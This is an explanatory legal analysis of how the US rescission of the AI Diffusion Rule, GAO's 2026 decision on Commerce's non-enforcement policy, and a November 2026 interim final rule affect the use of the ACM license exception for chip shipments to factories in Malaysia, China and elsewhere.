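In BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Commerce argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". These objections hardly apply to ACM, which reduced the burden on companies and was open to Malaysia on the same terms as Japan. Commerce did not mention ACM in the release.

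The May 2025 announcement was a press release, which could not remove ACM from the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS said it would publish a formal rescission, and did so 18 months later. Until then, ACM stayed in the Code, but BIS was not enforcing most of the license requirement that ACM relaxed.

### The slow repeal

BIS's first attempt to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule failed. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule's changes and issue a more streamlined framework. On 26 February 2026, it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. On 13 March, that office announced that BIS had withdrawn the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), whose author did not know why.

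Meanwhile, BIS kept amending the rules around ACM. In January 2026 it eased its licensing policy for sending some chips to China but did not change the part of the EAR that contains ACM. The "authorized" designer route was due to narrow after 13 April 2026, which would have affected ACM more directly, but that month BIS (2026) postponed the change by more than eight months. Designers therefore did not have to apply for approved status in April to keep using the route.

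ACM's designer condition came from BIS's separate rule on foundries and packaging companies. BIS was still maintaining that rule, and its non-enforcement policy named only the Diffusion Rule.

### The GAO decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce had bypassed Congress, and specifically whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

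GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It considered the planned rescission and the non-enforcement policy separately.

In a reply to GAO's questions on 30 January 2026, Commerce said that it had only begun rescinding the Diffusion Rule and that the text would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. The press release had been unclear on this point, because the web page used the word "announced" for the rescission while the PDF used "initiated". GAO largely agreed with Commerce about the rescission, finding that there was no final rescission to review and that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

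GAO found, however, that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, because it applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered, had future effect and changed how BIS would act. Commerce therefore had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

Commerce had made two main arguments against this. The first was that the press release was not a final action, based on a federal appeals court's test for whether an agency's action is final enough to challenge in court. GAO replied that a test for when private parties can sue does not determine what an agency must send to Congress. The instruction to staff was also complete, since Commerce had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments on it.

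Commerce also argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion. It cited a 2018 decision in which GAO found that a "zero-tolerance" policy for prosecuting people who entered the country illegally did not have to be submitted to Congress. GAO said the cases differed because the prosecution policy changed how the Justice Department used its resources, not people's legal rights or duties, whereas BIS was acting as though an entire regulation had already been rescinded.

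A closer comparison is the Education Department's 12-month leniency period for student-loan borrowers, which GAO had also found exempt. Payments remained due, interest kept accruing, and the department planned to bring penalties back afterwards. BIS had set no date for resuming enforcement. Commerce had also weakened its case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was an internal matter.

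GAO describes what happened more accurately than Commerce does, since the announcement was meant to let companies stop preparing for the new requirements. But if Commerce is right that the policy left exporters' legal duties unchanged, then companies that shipped chips without a license or an exception were violating a regulation that BIS had chosen not to enforce.

The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to consider that risk. The government has five years to bring a case under the export-control statute, so a later administration could in principle pursue shipments from this period. Companies would have a good reply, because they had relied on a public announcement. Pillsbury also cited General Prohibition 10, which restricts dealing in goods that a company knows were exported illegally. One unlicensed shipment could therefore cause trouble for later owners of the same chips.

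This gave ACM a modest use even where BIS was not enforcing the license requirement. Suppose a Taiwanese foundry sent chips to the family-owned factory in Penang in early 2026. If the foundry met ACM's conditions and kept the counts, the regulations themselves authorized the shipment, and it did not need to rely on the press release. This is an inference from GAO's finding that the Diffusion Rule was still in effect. Keeping the records would have been a fairly easy precaution for a company that already tracked its stock.

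GAO's decision changed little in practice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. According to Pillsbury, BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would.

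### What BIS was still enforcing

The non-enforcement policy also led exporters to ask whether they still needed a license, required since 2023, to ship advanced chips to businesses that fail the headquarters test. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the same section as the new worldwide requirement, which BIS was no longer enforcing.

BIS answered in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it had not, because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and the non-enforcement policy therefore did not cover shipments to these businesses. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered computers and other products containing the chips. A Chinese-owned server factory in Malaysia therefore needed a license throughout this period, while a Malaysian-owned one could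 in practice receive the same chips without a license.

The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the guidance did not address whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", a question lawyers had debated since 2023. It said BIS had arguably prolonged the debate by referring at one point to "ultimate parent companies" in the plural. For a joint venture, such as a factory owned half by a Malaysian company and half by a Chinese one, the answer could determine whether it needs a license and whether it can use ACM, which has the same headquarters test.

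Until further notice, BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using, storing and servicing chips they already had. It did not define "bona fide operators", and it did not extend this relief to factories.

A Chinese-owned factory cannot use ACM to qualify for the exemption in the guidance, because it fails ACM's headquarters test. Under the guidance, a company did not need a license if it could use one of the exceptions listed in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) of the EAR. ACM is on that list in BIS's *Part 740*, which reproduces the text as it stood in December 2025, but being listed only means that section 740.2 does not block the exception. The shipment must still meet ACM's own conditions.

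ACM is on the list of permitted exceptions because the same paragraph also restricts shipments to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, other than designated close partners, and companies can use only the listed exceptions there. If ACM had been left off, a Taiwanese-owned factory in a D:4 country could not have used it, even if the factory met every condition in section 740.28.

### Factories in D:1 and D:4 countries

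Factories in these countries had the strongest case for using ACM between the announcement and the formal rescission. A license requirement had applied there since 2023, and the TGL was due to expire for advanced chips at the end of 2025. If the TGL expired on schedule, ACM was the natural replacement for foreign-owned factories there.

BIS may no longer have been enforcing the license requirement there. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS wrote that its non-enforcement policy covered the destination-based requirements unless the chips were for businesses that failed the headquarters test. Baker McKenzie read this as covering every country outside the arms-embargoed destinations, which would include the rest of D:1 and D:4.

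However, there is a good argument that BIS would still enforce the license requirement for D:1 and D:4 countries. BIS kept enforcing the headquarters requirement because it came before the Diffusion Rule, and so did the requirement for D:1 and D:4 countries. A completely literal reading of BIS's sentence would also have freed foreign-owned factories inside China from the license requirement, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. A careful exporter would have assumed that it still needed a license or an exception.

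BIS does not appear to have said whether exporters could rely on ACM in these countries while it was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. GAO wrote that the non-enforcement policy had in effect suspended the rule's provisions on eligibility for exceptions. BIS can also suspend any license exception without notice.

Exporters could probably still rely on ACM. BIS never announced that it was suspending the exception, and in its guidance it referred exporters to a list that included ACM. To penalize a company for using ACM, BIS would have had to argue, based on a press release that did not mention the exception, that a provision still in its regulations had no force. This is an inference, so a company with a large shipment would have had good reason to ask BIS first.

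Foreign-owned factories inside China needed individual licenses once the TGL expired, and BIS's January 2026 policy did little to help them. BIS agreed to consider applications case by case for chips such as the H200, but only for exports from the United States. It would still presume denial for chips shipped from a foundry in Taiwan.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. In the press release announcing the new rule (BIS 2026), BIS attributed the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The release concerns remote access to chips and does not mention ACM.

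BIS removed the worldwide license requirement but added a narrower one for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule also restored the earlier license requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. It removed some of the Diffusion Rule's license exceptions, presumably AIA and LPP, but kept ACM.

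As a result, ACM may matter more in Malaysia now than it did before the rescission. BIS never enforced the worldwide requirement against the Malaysian-owned factory in Penang, so the factory's suppliers had little need for an exception. They now need a license or an exception to send it advanced chips. If ACM's conditions are unchanged, they can use ACM, since Malaysia is not an arms-embargoed destination. BIS put the new requirement in the same paragraph of the EAR that had contained the worldwide one, which supports the view that ACM applies.

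Only two of the five moves in the earlier supply chain example need authorization under the new rule, and ACM could cover both: the shipment of wafers to the Malaysian packaging firm and the transfer from that firm to the nearby testing company.

BIS probably kept the exemption because a license requirement for Malaysia creates the same problem for Malaysian factories that the worldwide requirement would have created for factories everywhere.

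The new requirement for the five countries also exempts chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. ACM requires no regular reports, so an American company with a factory in Penang might prefer it, unless BIS decides to apply the reporting condition to its manufacturing shipments too.

The table shows how the position changed for different factories. It assumes that each factory is privately owned, that the chips and their final customers meet ACM's other conditions, and that BIS has not changed those conditions.

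| Factory | From 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican-owned, in Mexico | License requirement not enforced | No license required |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | License requirement not enforced | License required, but ACM probably available |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | License requirement not enforced | No license required if the exporter reports the shipment |
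| Taiwanese-owned, in a D:1 or D:4 country without an arms embargo | Enforcement unclear; ACM probably available | License required, but ACM probably available |
| Chinese-owned, in Malaysia | License required; ACM unavailable | License required; ACM unavailable |
| Taiwanese-owned, in China | License required once the TGL expired; ACM unavailable | License required; ACM unavailable |

The new requirement also makes the Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint about repairs more pressing. If a customer in Thailand sends a faulty server back to the Malaysian-owned factory that built it, the return is a shipment to Malaysia, so it now needs an authorization that ACM cannot provide.

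BIS added another control that could limit the use of ACM. Companies now need a license to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from arms-embargoed destinations. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, counted across data centers that operate as one. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

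In the earlier example of a Malaysian factory that builds servers for a Chinese company's data center in Indonesia, a foundry that knows where the servers are going may now need a license even to send the chips to the factory. ACM probably would not remove that requirement. License exceptions generally apply to controls based on the item and its destination, while the new control depends on how the customer will use the chips.
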